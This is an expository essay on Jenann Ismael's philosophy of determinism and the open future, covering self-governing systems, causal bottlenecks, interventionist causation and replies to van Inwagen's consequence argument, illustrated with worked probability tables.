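# Self-governing physical systems and the open future in deterministic physics

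## Why does deterministic physics seem to close the future?

Determinism is the thesis that the total state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. Newton's mechanics is the standard example. Many people have concluded that determinism makes the future as closed as the past, and that someone agonising over a choice is only waiting to find out what the early universe determined long ago. Jenann Ismael, a philosopher of physics at Johns Hopkins University, disagrees. She thinks the future is open for a decision-making system inside a deterministic universe, because the system's own thinking helps make that future.

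The worry she answers comes from both the form of the laws and the picture of time that relativity introduced, two sources that people easily confuse.

### Laws that take states to states

Imagine a universe that consists of two dials, each showing a digit from 0 to 9. Every second, the left dial changes to the right dial's old digit, and the right dial changes to the last digit of the sum of the two old digits. If the left dial starts at 1 and the right at 3, they read 3 and 4 after one second, 4 and 7 after two, and 7 and 1 after three, since 4 plus 7 is 11. The rule allows no other sequence from that start. It also works backwards. If the dials now read 7 and 1, the right dial must have read 7 a second earlier, and the left dial must have read 4, because 4 is the only digit that gives a sum ending in 1 when added to 7.

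The rule needs the whole state as its input. Someone who sees only the 1 on the left dial can't predict what that dial will show next, because that depends entirely on the right one. The calculation also assumes that the two dials are all there is. If a hand turned one of them, the prediction would fail, and a correct one would have to start from a larger state that included the hand.

Physics has the same structure on a larger scale. Let S(t) be the total state of the universe at time t. Determinism requires that for any two times t and u, the laws supply a function that turns S(t) into S(u). In Newton's mechanics, S(t) is a list of the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of every particle, and the laws are differential equations, which give the rate at which those quantities change. Ismael points out in *Physics and Free Will*, a draft book preface, that the equations yield exact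 predictions only for a closed system, one that nothing outside influences. No tennis ball or planet is ever completely closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives an example in which a woman looks up, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. The state of the whole solar system a month earlier did not fix that the star's light would reach her eye. Determinism therefore has to be defined in terms of the state of the whole universe.

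*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) defines determinism only as a map from earlier states to later ones, but the laws in question usually run both ways. Today's state fixes the state of the world in 1900 just as firmly as the state in 1900 fixes today's, yet people don't find this troubling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the difference to a habit of thinking of the past as already settled and beyond anyone's control. If that is right, the laws close the future only for someone who also assumes that the past is fixed.

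### Laplace's intelligence

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated determinism by imagining an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and where everything was at a single instant, and that could do the calculations. For such a being "nothing would be uncertain", past or future.

This makes deliberation seem pointless. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a job in a distant city. She weighs the salary, the friends she would leave, and her parents' health. A billion years earlier, Laplace's intelligence could have predicted her decision and every thought leading to it. She controls neither the laws nor the early universe, and everything she does follows from the two together. Philosophers call this line of thought the consequence argument.

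A world can be deterministic even if no such intelligence exists to predict its future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites mathematical work showing that no intelligence within a world remotely like this one could have the computing power for the job, and in chaotic systems tiny errors about the starting state grow until they swamp any forecast. But these limits on prediction do little to solve the problem for the person with the job offer. If her answer follows from the state of the world before she was born, it follows whether or not anybody works it out.

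A better reply separates determinism from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. The dials read 7 and 1 at the third second because they read 4 and 7 a second earlier, and different earlier readings would have led to different later ones. In a deterministic universe, the woman's decision is likewise one of the events through which the earlier state of the world leads to her moving or staying. If she had decided differently, she would have acted differently, so her deliberation does have an effect. Ismael still has to answer a subtler objection, that the course of the deliberation also follows from the earlier state, and so there seems to be nothing left for the woman to settle.

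### The four-dimensional universe, from outside and from within

Relativity treats space and time as a four-dimensional manifold of events, each with three coordinates in space and one in time. It provides no universe-wide "now", so there is no single process in which the whole universe comes into being moment by moment. In the interview *Transformation, the Situated Self and Philosophy of Physics*, Ismael told Marshall that past and future are no more intrinsically different than east and west.

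On this picture, tomorrow's decision has its place among the events just as last year's does. The person deliberating tonight seems to be like a traveller who has not yet reached the next town, though the town is already there. This way of closing the future does not require determinism, because a coin toss that no law fixed in advance would also have its place in the manifold. Laplace's way does not require the manifold, because his universe unfolds in time. An argument against one of them could therefore leave the other unaffected.

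Ismael's *Time and the Visual Imagination* traces some of the most stubborn misunderstandings about time to the pictures that physicists use to calculate and teach. A spacetime diagram lets its reader see all of history at a glance, but no one in the universe is in a position to see history that way.

Ismael's position therefore rests on a distinction between the view from outside and the view from inside. The view from outside is a description of all events and their relations that favours no standpoint among them. Ismael does not believe that anybody could literally occupy it. In a note to *The Open Universe*, the fullest statement of her position, she explains that she means whatever stays the same when one switches between the perspectives of different observers within the universe. The view from inside belongs to an embedded agent, a system that represents and acts on a world of which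 it is a part. Such an agent has a here and a now, records of what has happened, and decisions to make.

The inside view differs from the outside view in more than how much information it contains, as chess illustrates. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, notes that both players always see the entire board, so neither lacks any information about the position. But they relate differently to the next few moves. White has to predict Black's moves from past play and whatever else she knows about her opponent, correcting her guesses as the game goes on, whereas she decides her own moves by working out what to play.

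The outside view is harmless in most of science. Nothing a person does tonight will alter the large-scale structure of the universe, so a cosmologist can safely describe the universe as if from outside it. Ismael objects when philosophers use the outside view to correct the inside one, claiming that the openness of the future is an illusion because the four-dimensional description doesn't include it.

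### Conditional probability, screening off and causal diagrams

We need some tools from probability and the study of causation to say what a decision contributes when the decision itself has causes. An everyday case is enough to introduce them.

Mara goes to work by bicycle or by bus. At breakfast she checks the weather forecast and decides which to take. She usually does what she decided, but sometimes she misses the bus and has to cycle, or finds a flat tyre and takes the bus. Here are a hundred invented mornings.

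| Forecast | Decided on the bus | Decided on the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Rain (40 mornings) | 30 mornings; took the bus on 27 | 10 mornings; took the bus on 1 |
| Dry (60 mornings) | 10 mornings; took the bus on 9 | 50 mornings; took the bus on 5 |

Mara took the bus on 42 of 100 mornings, so the plain probability that she takes it is 0.42. A conditional probability counts only the mornings when something else was true. Rain was forecast on 40 of the mornings, and she took the bus on 28 of those, so P(bus | rain forecast), read as "the probability of the bus given a rain forecast", is 0.7. Given a dry forecast, it is 14 out of 60, or about 0.23. The forecast therefore helps predict whether she will take the bus.

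Now suppose the colleague already knows that she decided on the bus. With a rain forecast she then took it on 27 mornings out of 30, and with a dry forecast on 9 out of 10. That is 0.9 both times. On the mornings when she decided to cycle, the probability of the bus is 0.1 whatever the forecast. Once the colleague knows the decision, the forecast tells him nothing more about how she will travel. The decision *screens off* the forecast from the journey:

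P(bus | decision, forecast) = P(bus | decision).

A causal diagram shows why the numbers come out like this. It has a point for each factor and an arrow wherever one factor directly influences another:

forecast → decision → journey ← flat tyre

The forecast affects the journey only through Mara's decision, so it adds no information about the journey for someone who already knows what she decided. This depends on the absence of other arrows. If wet weather also caused punctures, the forecast would carry some information about the journey even for someone who knew her decision. The same could happen if a hidden factor, such as tiredness, affected both what she decides and whether she manages to do it.

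Screening off does not make the decision uncaused. The forecast influences Mara, who decides to take the bus three times in four when it predicts rain and one time in six when it does not. The probabilities also do not require any chance in the laws of nature. Every missed bus may have a complete physical explanation, with most of the details left out of the table.

Ismael draws a diagram of this shape for action in general. An agent's history influences its decision, the decision influences the action, and other factors such as mood, hunger and unconscious bias influence the action directly. The decision matters more in some cases than in others. A gambler may decide to stop but keep gambling, while raising one's arm depends almost entirely on the decision. When the dependence is strong, predicting the action requires predicting the decision. Mara's colleague can look at the sky and make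 a reasonable guess about what she will decide. Mara at breakfast is in a different position, because she is about to make the decision that is missing from the diagram.

### Ismael's texts and her thesis

Ismael developed this position over more than a decade. According to her abstract on the web page *Determinism, Free Will*, the 2012 book chapter "Decision and the Open Future" asks where people get the image of a future that is still coming into being, and whether that image has any literal content. In *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael (2016) asked the broader question of whether a decision can be a foregone conclusion, beginning with an account of what a self is. The 2019 paper, in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its forecast to a counterpredictive device, a machine that takes a prediction of its own output and does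 the opposite. The 2023 chapter "Rethinking Time and Determinism" turns to relativity and asks whether the events in an agent's past light cone, those from which light or a slower signal could have reached it, are enough to fix what it does next.

"The Open Universe" combines these ideas. Its question comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who wrote in 1979 that the hardest of time's asymmetries to understand is the feeling that potentialities become actualities as time passes. In May 2023, the Australasian Philosophical Review's *Call for Proposals for Open Peer Commentaries* invited replies to the article. The article and commentaries appeared in a volume dated 2024, and Ismael's response to her critics followed online in August 2025.

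Her thesis is that even if the laws are fully deterministic, an embedded agent's beliefs about what it will do affect what it does, so it can take any prediction of its own choice as a reason to choose otherwise. Until it decides, it cannot treat anything about its choice as a settled fact to be discovered. In her view, the future that depends on the choice is open for that agent, and more information would not close it, because the decision has yet to be made.

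None of this relies on indeterministic physics. In *Interview by Andres Lomena Cantos about How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael says that it is an open question whether physics is deterministic, and that she works mostly within a deterministic setting because people usually think the threat to freedom lies there. On most readings, quantum mechanics includes events that no earlier state fixes, but she does not think they help make us free, since a person has no more control over a random event in an atom than over the early universe.

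Distinguishing this from ignorance is harder. Ismael contrasts two kinds of case. If a wall blocks the view, or a gauge lets air out of the tyre it is measuring, there is a fact the observer fails to learn, such as what is behind the wall or what the pressure was before the measurement. An election forecast that changes how people vote is different, because making the forecast changes the result it describes. She calls this interference, and she thinks an agent's beliefs about its own choices are like the election forecast rather than the wall.

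The philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, who call the outside view "Olympian", ask what it would mean for such limits on an agent to be more than limits on what it can know. Mara's breakfast has one outcome when described from outside, and a critic can accept everything about interference and still say that the openness is a fact about Mara's state of mind. Ismael replies that the outside description has no special claim to show how things really are, since it would be incomplete without the thoughts and choices of the creatures inside.

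## What makes a physical system self-governing?

If a person's thinking helps make the future, some physical process must count as deciding. The atoms in Mara's brain obey the same laws as the atoms in her bicycle, so her ability to choose must lie in how her brain's atoms are organised. In *Self-Organization and Self-Governance*, Ismael (2010) describes that organisation by contrasting two ways a system with many parts can come to act as a unit.

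### Order without a centre

A termite colony builds elaborate structures, stores food for the winter and sends out foraging parties, all without an overall plan. Each termite responds in a programmed way to its immediate surroundings, unaware of what most of the others are doing. This is self-organisation, in which many local interactions produce order across a whole system with no central place where information comes together.

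Slime mould shows the mechanism in more detail. It usually lives as separate cells, but when food runs short the cells release a substance called cAMP, which makes the cells it reaches release more. The concentration builds into a spiral pattern. Each cell moves towards the highest concentration, so they all end up at the centre of the spiral, where they form a stalk and a cap that spreads spores. Lasers are another example. Excited atoms at first emit separate trains of light waves, but once the light is strong enough, the combined wave forces the atoms that produced it to oscillate in step.

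In both cases, information about the whole affects the parts. The chemical field reflects where the cells are and guides each of them. But nothing combines that information with anything else before the cells respond. The concentration at each spot acts directly on the cell there, and the cell's make-up fixes in advance how it responds.

### A ship steered by its map

Ismael's main example of self-governance is a ship that steers by a map. The ship here includes its crew, instruments and computers as well as its hull. Each crew member follows a simple script, such as reading one dial and passing on the number. Even the captain does not need a plan for the whole ship in his head, because the information is combined on the map.

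A cycle of navigation starts with perception, as the crew take sightings and read the instruments. They use the results to mark the ship's position on a map that already holds information about the coast. The officers compare that position with the destination, evaluate the possible routes and decide on a course. They then send commands to the people who set the sails and the rudder, and the ship moves. The next sightings depend partly on where those commands took the ship, so each decision affects the next. Ismael thinks the conscious, deliberating part of the mind is related to the body in much the same way. The senses feed a unified model of the body in its surroundings, and decisions based on that model move the limbs.

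The stages need not be separate. If the map and the ship affect each other continuously, two coupled equations can describe them. Write M for the state of the map and X for the position and motion of the ship:

dM/dt = f(M, X)

dX/dt = g(X, M)

In the first equation, the rate at which the map changes depends on both the map and the ship, and in the second, so does the rate at which the ship changes. A fuller version would add the wind and the coast. These are ordinary deterministic equations. Ismael compares the arrangement to two pendulums on one wall that disturb each other through vibrations. Pendulums don't govern themselves, so self-government must require more than coupling.

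Unlike the pendulums and the slime mould, the ship also has a map that keeps facts about the world, such as where the harbour is, separate from the ship's current position. The crew can therefore use the same stored fact about the harbour from anywhere at sea.

Ismael turns this into a test by looking at a system's response function, the mapping from each stimulus to the response it produces. In a self-governing system, the response function itself changes from moment to moment as the system updates its estimate of where it is and what it still has to do. The sight of a certain lighthouse may call for a left turn on the way out and no turn on the way home. Other systems' response functions can also change, as when parts wear out or a frog embryo develops new responses on an inborn schedule, but these changes don't track the system's circumstances. Conditioning does track them, but only after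 repeated pressure from the environment. That works when circumstances change slowly, but an animal that roams freely changes its location too quickly for conditioning to keep up.

This flexibility takes a lot of computation, so it is worth having only for some behaviour. The heart beats and the immune system fights infections without any decision from the person. Ismael thinks almost every self-governing system has a decision-making loop on top of many self-organising processes.

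### Why the decision is a causal bottleneck

A storm warning, a low fuel reading or a message from the owners can affect the ship's rudder only by changing what is on the map and then the course that the officers choose. The choice of course is a causal bottleneck, a point through which influences from the past must pass to affect the outcome. Ismael calls the map a "causal nexus", a place where many influences meet. Similarly, the forecast, Mara's memory of last week's soaking and her wish for some exercise all affect her journey through one decision.

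A bottleneck also gives outsiders a convenient place to intervene. Someone who wants a friend to pack a suitcase can ask, and the friend's brain will coordinate the arms and legs. If a legislature wants Walmart to stop selling bullets, it can order head office to stop the sales instead of visiting every shop. An ant colony has no such bottleneck, so changing its behaviour means changing conditions in many places at once.

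In Ismael's diagram of action, some influences, such as mood, hunger and strength of will, affect what a person does without going through the decision. A man may resolve to be patient in a meeting and then snap at a colleague because he is hungry. But hunger can also act through his decisions, as when he notices it and postpones the meeting until after lunch. Self-government depends on which route an influence takes. With weakness of will, the person has made a decision, but it has too little control over what the body does. Someone whose actions mostly bypassed their decisions would govern themselves very little, however carefully they deliberated.

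### From rocks to planners

Ismael uses "agent" more broadly than most philosophers. In her thin sense, even a rock rolling down a hill or a snowflake melting in the sun is an agent, because some of the things that happen are things it does. The thick sense covers only systems that deliberate about what to do. She starts with the thin sense to build up to the thick one in small steps, none of them mysterious.

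The intermediate steps include dogs following a scent, ants leaving chemical trails to food, and squirrels burying nuts for the winter. The nuts a squirrel buries in autumn feed it months later, but that doesn't show that the squirrel has any representation of winter. Ismael stresses that we know very little about how other animals handle information about time. The ants are easier to interpret. A trail may lead to spilled sugar, but no single ant has the information that the sugar is there. A person watching the trail can work that out and decide where to clean. In a self-governing system, something inside the system does what that person does, using the overall pattern to guide what happens next.

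Agents at the top of the scale represent time explicitly. They store information about their own past, form plans and choose actions for the traces those actions will leave, as someone does when she plants a walnut tree for her grandchildren. All the animals on the scale rely on scents, tracks and other records in their surroundings, and these records exist only under certain thermodynamic conditions. In *Architects of Our Own Experience*, a thesis that builds on Ismael's book, Evans (2024) argues that people are freest when they deliberately change their own cognitive processes.

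In *The Practical Arrow*, the philosopher Huw Price asks whether an observer that represents itself is necessarily an agent. He imagines angels that watch the world without affecting it. Ismael agrees that self-representation is not enough for agency in the thick sense. A deliberating agent needs a connection from its thoughts to events in the world, and an internal organisation for using its effects to reach a goal. The angels lack the connection, while rocks, planets and tornadoes affect the world but lack the organisation.

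In *Agency in Physics*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020) describes agency as the breakdown of an approximation that made a system's dynamics look closed, whereas Ismael's account depends more on what happens inside the agent.

### The corporation and the place of consciousness

In *How Physics Makes Us Free*, Ismael compares the self to a corporation. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the corporation has many parts doing different jobs and an executive committee that makes most of the important decisions. The committee has better access than any other part to what is happening inside and outside the company, though it still misses things. It weighs everything it has learned and sends its decisions to the departments. Ismael offers this picture to replace Descartes's soul, a single indivisible thing that does the thinking.

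She also compares the self to a jury. When the physicist Sean Carroll pointed out in *Jenann Ismael on Connecting Physics to the World of Experience* that the inside of a brain looks like a mess, she agreed that a mind can be as noisy as a jury room. But the verdict comes from the jury as a whole, and in her view a person's considered decision belongs to the person as a whole.

Ismael argues that the committee is a function, which many brain processes could carry out together. Even on the ship, the map could be a database spread over several computers. In both cases, something must combine the information, compare the options and control the result. This is a reply to the objection that neuroscientists find no single place in the brain where decisions are made. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has made a similar argument to that objection, often comparing minds to termite colonies.

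Consciousness is harder to fit into the comparison between a self and a corporation. The Notre Dame reviewer complains that the role of conscious experience in self-governance remains unclear. A corporation isn't conscious, and although its committee members are, using their consciousness to explain how the self works would mean explaining a mind by putting smaller minds inside it. According to the reviewer, Ismael admits in the book that the role of consciousness in human decision-making is still unclear. The reviewer doesn't think this gap threatens her overall picture.

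Ismael has since told Carroll that she was "deliberately avoiding" the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why the brain's processing comes with any experience at all. She takes this to be what remains once we have described everything the brain does. In "The Open Universe" she lets readers hold whatever view they like about it, and in her 2025 response she says she has no views about what consciousness consists in.

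This seems reasonable for much of her argument. If a system's predictions about itself can change what it does, they can do so whether or not the system feels anything. But Penrose's original puzzle was about the feeling that possibilities are turning into facts. An account of self-governance may explain why an agent has to treat its future as unsettled without explaining why this feels like anything.

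### A thermostat and a chess program

Dennett denies that talk of beliefs and goals becomes literally true at any principled point on the scale from amoebas to people. He thinks we describe a system as a decision-maker when doing so helps us predict it, and that this works for termite colonies as well as for people. Ismael thinks such talk is literally true of self-governing systems, because it describes a process that actually produces their behaviour.

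A simple thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it gets warmer. The heating changes the next temperature reading, so there is a feedback loop. But the thermostat always responds to a given temperature in the same way, and it has no stored picture of the house and no options to compare. If somebody turns the dial, its response function changes, but the decision came from outside. A thermostat that slowly learns the household's habits is closer to a conditioned animal. A more elaborate controller might keep a model of the house, take in tomorrow's weather forecast and compare several heating schedules before selecting one. It would have a small self-governing loop. Ismael also applies the term broadly, and counts missiles that navigate by onboard GPS as self-governing.

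A chess program comes closer to governing itself than the simple thermostat does. It keeps a representation of the board, including which side it is playing. It tries out sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best prospects. It may therefore reply differently in different games when its opponent moves a knight to the same square.

However, this depends on what we count as the stimulus. If it is the whole board position, a deterministic program with no other memory will always give the same reply, so its response function is as fixed as the thermostat's. Ismael recognises a related difficulty in a footnote, saying that nobody has found a neutral way to decide what counts as the stimulus. An enormous table that listed a move for every position could also match the program's play exactly without comparing any options, so we have to look at how each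 one produces its moves to tell them apart. Ismael can accept this, because her claim is about the process behind the behaviour, but it means that flexible behaviour is only evidence of self-governance.

The program still falls well short of a person, because its designers gave it the goal of winning and it can't choose a different one. Yet Ismael endorses Rovelli's description of a deterministic chess computer as a system that considers alternative futures and helps determine which one happens. She says that any system that uses information to guide behaviour shares the features of our mental life that matter to her argument.

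The clear cases differ in kind. The ship has a process that pools information and compares options, and the termite colony doesn't. Systems that have such a process differ in degree, in how much behaviour it controls, how rich its model is and how far ahead it looks. The boundary itself is probably blurred too, since a system might pool only a little of its information or compare only two crude options. When Carroll asked whether cats, worms and bacteria are selves, Ismael declined to pick a point where selfhood begins, partly because "self" has several meanings and partly because so much about animal minds is unknown. Dennett may well be right that no sharp threshold exists, but that doesn't make a termite colony a decision-maker.

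## If a decision has causes, do those causes compel it?

Mara's decision largely controls how she travels to work, but the decision also has causes, in a chain that goes back to long before she was born. Someone could accept everything about self-governance and still think that this chain forces her to decide as she does. But the best-known argument that determinism rules out free will has no premise about force, so it needs a separate answer.

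### The consequence argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that free will and determinism conflict in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975), and in a later book he gave the consequence argument its name. Evans quotes the version that Ismael discusses, which goes roughly like this:

1. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together entail every truth about the future.
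2. The past is not under our control.
3. The laws of nature are not under our control.
4. The past and the laws entail our actions.
5. Therefore, our actions are not under our control.

To apply this to Mara, let H be a complete description of the universe at some moment in the age of the dinosaurs, L a statement of all the laws, and B the statement that she takes the bus on Tuesday. If determinism is true and she does take the bus, then H and L entail B, meaning that they cannot both be true while B is false. Mara had no say in what the dinosaurs did, and she can't change how gravity works. The argument's conclusion is that she has no say in whether she takes the bus.

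The last step relies on what *The Consequence Argument* calls a transfer of powerlessness. If Mara has no control over certain facts, and those facts guarantee another one, it seems that she has no control over that one either. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, set out van Inwagen's formal version. Write Np for "p is true, and no one has or ever had any choice about it", □p for "p is necessarily true", and p ⊃ q for "if p, then q". The argument uses two rules:

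Alpha: from □p, infer Np.

Beta: from Np and N(p ⊃ q), infer Nq.

It then takes seven steps:

1. □((H & L) ⊃ B), from determinism.
2. □(H ⊃ (L ⊃ B)), which is the same statement rearranged.
3. N(H ⊃ (L ⊃ B)), by Alpha.
4. NH, the premise that the past is fixed.
5. N(L ⊃ B), by Beta from steps 3 and 4.
6. NL, the premise that the laws are fixed.
7. NB, by Beta from steps 5 and 6.

The philosophers McKay and Johnson found a counterexample to Beta, even though Beta looks obvious. Suppose Mara leaves a coin in her pocket all day, though she could have tossed it. She couldn't have made sure that it landed heads, so she seems to have had no choice about the fact that it didn't. The same goes for tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that she had no choice about the fact that it landed neither heads nor tails. This is false, because she could have tossed it.

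Van Inwagen's repair changes what it means to have no choice about something. As Sider presents it in *Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument*, a truth is unalterable only if nothing anyone could ever have done *might* have made it false. A toss might have produced heads, so the coin's not landing heads was alterable, and the counterexample fails. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* points out that the new premises claim more than the old ones did, and argues that only one of the two needs strengthening. Hausmann thinks philosophers can now stop asking whether the argument is valid and ask whether its premises are true.

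### Seeing a value and setting it

Some philosophers think that the past exerts force on people. Ferraiolo, in *Against compatibilism* (2004), claims that if determinism is true, conditions beyond an agent's control ultimately compel everything the agent chooses and does. Whether that's right depends on what causation is.

Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell argued that physics has no use for causes. Its laws relate states of the whole world, and they work equally well in both directions in time. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age". In 1979, Nancy Cartwright replied that we need causes to decide how to act, because we can't tell good strategies from useless ones if we know only which things occur together. For example, smoking causes both bad breath and cancer, so bad breath is a sign of a higher risk of cancer, but treating bad breath doesn't prevent cancer.

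The interventionist account of causation, which Ismael takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, makes this difference precise. An intervention on a variable sets its value from outside, overriding its usual causes. To isolate the variable's effect on an outcome, the intervention must affect the outcome only through that variable and be uncorrelated with the outcome's other causes. One variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, or at least its probability.

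Here are a thousand invented people, half of whom smoke.

| | Bad breath | Fresh breath |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers (500 people) | 400 people; 80 developed cancer | 100 people; 20 developed cancer |
| Non-smokers (500 people) | 100 people; 5 developed cancer | 400 people; 20 developed cancer |

Among the 500 people with bad breath, 85 developed cancer, or 17%. Among the 500 with fresh breath, 40 did, or 8%. A doctor who notices a patient's bad breath should therefore raise her estimate of the risk. But smokers have a 20% rate of cancer whatever their breath is like, and non-smokers have a 5% rate. The causal diagram is

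bad breath ← smoking → cancer

Now suppose that the doctor gives everyone a mint that works perfectly. This removes the arrow from smoking to breath, because breath no longer depends on who smokes, but it leaves the arrow from smoking to cancer alone. Half the population still smokes, so 125 people out of 1,000 still develop cancer. If she had instead given everyone bad breath, the number would also have been 125. Pearl writes *do* for setting a value, as opposed to seeing it:

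P(cancer | bad breath) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.17

P(cancer | do(bad breath)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125

Both lines use the same cancer rates, 0.2 for smokers and 0.05 for non-smokers, but the proportion of smokers differs. Of the people who happen to have bad breath, 80% smoke, but of the people the doctor gives bad breath to, only 50% do. Stopping everyone from smoking would cut the number of cancers from 125 to 50.

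We can't establish any of this from the table alone. People with bad breath might instead take up smoking to hide it, so that the arrows run from bad breath to smoking and from smoking to cancer. That could produce exactly the same table, but mints would then discourage smoking and bring the cancer rate down to 8%. Observation alone therefore can't distinguish the two diagrams, even though they imply different results if somebody intervenes.

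Critics object that this account is circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Strandin, in *Higher Seminar in the Philosophy of Science*, accepts that the account can't define causation in non-causal terms, and notes Woodward's reply that he never meant it to. Ismael takes the same view. For her purposes, the account only has to show what information a causal claim adds to a correlation or a law.

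### What the laws of physics leave out

One of Ismael's examples, which Evans retells, is Boyle's law. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays constant. If the product is 12 in some units, a volume of 3 goes with a pressure of 4. The equation doesn't make either quantity the cause of the other. But someone who pushes in a piston until the volume is 2 raises the pressure to 6, while someone who takes weights off a freely moving piston until the pressure is 3 lets the gas expand to a volume of 4. The direction of influence depends on which quantity they change.

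In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, Ismael applies the same idea to a car engine. Suppose a trainee mechanic learns a rule for calculating the state of the whole engine at one time from its state at another. He could use the rule to predict everything the engine did, as long as nothing outside interfered with it. But he couldn't repair the engine, because he wouldn't know how each part responds when its input varies freely. The camshaft and the valves restrict each other's movements, so the rule for the whole engine covers only a few of the things each part could do by itself. Two engines could follow the same overall rule and still respond differently when someone reached in and moved a part.

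Ismael thinks that deterministic laws, applied to the whole universe, are like the rule for the engine. They relate one total state to another, but they don't pick out one local event as making another happen. Nothing outside the universe could intervene on it. Ismael quotes Pearl's remark that if a model includes everything, "causality disappears because interventions disappear" (*Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation*, 2007). We get causes back by drawing a boundary around part of the world and asking what would happen if something at the boundary varied.

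A critic might put the boundary at the beginning of time and argue that the early universe influences Mara, because she might have cycled if it had been different. Ismael can agree. But the laws also run backwards, like the rule for the two dials, and no one concludes that tonight's events compel the early universe. The equations show how the two states depend on each other, but not that either compels the other.

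Mara's decision can therefore appear in two kinds of model. A psychologist studying commuters might include her upbringing and the weather, and treat her decision as a response to them. Mara, wondering what to do, needs a narrower model in which her decision varies and the weather stays fixed, so that she can compare getting wet with waiting for a bus. Ismael argues that the wider model doesn't override the narrower one. We choose between them according to the question we need to answer.

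Given the actual early universe and deterministic laws, Mara can decide in only one way, so supposing that she decides differently means supposing something that the laws rule out. Ismael says that the laws don't settle anything about such cases. That seems right about what would happen after the different decision, because the laws alone don't settle what to keep fixed once we have suspended them at one point. But given the early universe, they do settle whether the different decision occurs, and a defender of the consequence argument can use that.

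Still, the account helps separate causation from compulsion. A man in handcuffs is compelled to stay where he is because deciding differently would make no difference. Addiction is a partial case, because deciding to stop has only a limited effect. Mara's decision, by contrast, raises the probability that she takes the bus from 0.1 to 0.9. This test misses some kinds of compulsion. A man with a gun to his head hands over his wallet because he decides to, but he is not acting freely in the ordinary sense. The gun takes away his freedom by making every other option terrible, whereas the early universe did not make cycling a terrible option for Mara.

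### Where the idea of a push comes from

If physics contains no compulsion, we need to explain why determinism sounds like compulsion. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought people get the idea of compulsion from their own experience and wrongly project it onto events in nature. They see one billiard ball hit another and imagine the second one has to move, though all they observe is one motion followed by another.

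Ismael adds an account of the experience Hume had in mind. She imagines a parent in a video arcade who rests a hand on a games console and notices that something on the screen moves whenever the hand does. After experimenting with the knobs and pedals, the parent is playing the game and feels present in it. This feeling comes from repeatedly doing something, seeing what changes, and responding. Similarly, a driver who has pressed the accelerator a thousand times comes to feel that the pedal *makes* the car go faster.

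Part of Ismael's evidence is that this sense of control changes with the feedback. A blind person who uses a cane can come to feel the ground at its tip, and someone who loses control of a limb can stop feeling present in it. She concludes that the pushes and pulls we feel connect our ideas rather than events in the world. When people learn that the laws are deterministic, they extend a feeling that belongs to throwing balls and pressing pedals, and imagine the early universe pushing them in a similar way.

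Hume's story about where we got the idea of compulsion can't refute compulsion by itself. People also got their idea of heat from feeling warm, and heat turned out to be real. Perhaps the feeling of pushing is how we first detect a compulsion that exists in nature. Hume's story needs support from the earlier argument about physics. Because the equations work in both directions and relate whole states, we have no scientific reason to add a push, and Hume's story explains why we wanted to add one anyway. Someone could still believe in causal compulsion on other philosophical grounds, but could no longer claim to have learned it from physics.

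### Does the consequence argument need compulsion?

Ismael's account of compulsion answers Ferraiolo, but to answer van Inwagen she has to reject one of his premises. His definition of determinism, which *van Inwagen on Free Will* sets out, concerns only what entails what. Neither that definition nor his inference rules, Alpha and Beta, mention causes or forces, so all seven steps of his argument would stand even if we removed causes and forces from our picture of nature.

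She rejects two, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She denies that the past is entirely outside our control, because under deterministic laws a different decision tonight would have required a slightly different past. She also denies that the laws are entirely outside our control. On her view, the laws that describe the universe as a whole summarise the pattern of everything that ever happens, including what people do, so people's actions help make the laws what they are. Evans reports that she compares this with *Hamlet*, which is a tragedy because of what Hamlet and the others do in it. The fact that the play is a tragedy doesn't force Hamlet to do those things.

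The claim about the laws is the weaker of the two. The Notre Dame reviewer imagines a world of particles that obey Newton's laws and the law of electrical attraction. These are local laws about how things behave when they interact, and they seem to make that world deterministic once we add that nothing else exists. It's hard to see which of these laws Mara helps to make. Even if every law is a summary of what happens, a person who contributes one event to a pattern covering all of history has very little control over that pattern. The reviewer suggests that Ismael could drop this claim and rely only on the one about the past, since rejecting one premise is enough to answer the argument.

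That would put her in an established camp. Cyr and Gilley describe two traditional kinds of compatibilist, people who think that free will and determinism can both be real. One kind says that if Mara had cycled, the past would have been different, and the other says that the laws would have been. Neither claims that Mara can change the past or break a law. Both have to give up something that most people find obvious, and Cyr and Gilley criticise three recent philosophers for trying to avoid this without admitting it.

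Christian List argues that an agent's psychological state can leave several options open even when its physical state leaves only one, because many different physical states can produce the same psychological state. Cyr and Gilley reply with the example of a video game. The screen shows situation A, and the player thinks she can reach either B or C. But the code is in a state from which the game can only go to B. A different state of the code would have looked the same on screen and led to C, but the code isn't in that state. They think that if the player knew this, she would conclude that C was never available.

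The comparison also tests Ismael's claim that the wider model doesn't override the narrower one, but it doesn't fully fit Mara's situation. In an ordinary game, the next screen depends on which button the player presses, so the state of the code alone can't settle it. If the code did settle it alone, the buttons wouldn't work and the player would have no influence over the game. Mara's situation differs from both because the physical state that leads to her bus ride includes her brain and leads there through her decision. The fact that this state settles the outcome therefore doesn't show that her decision has no effect.

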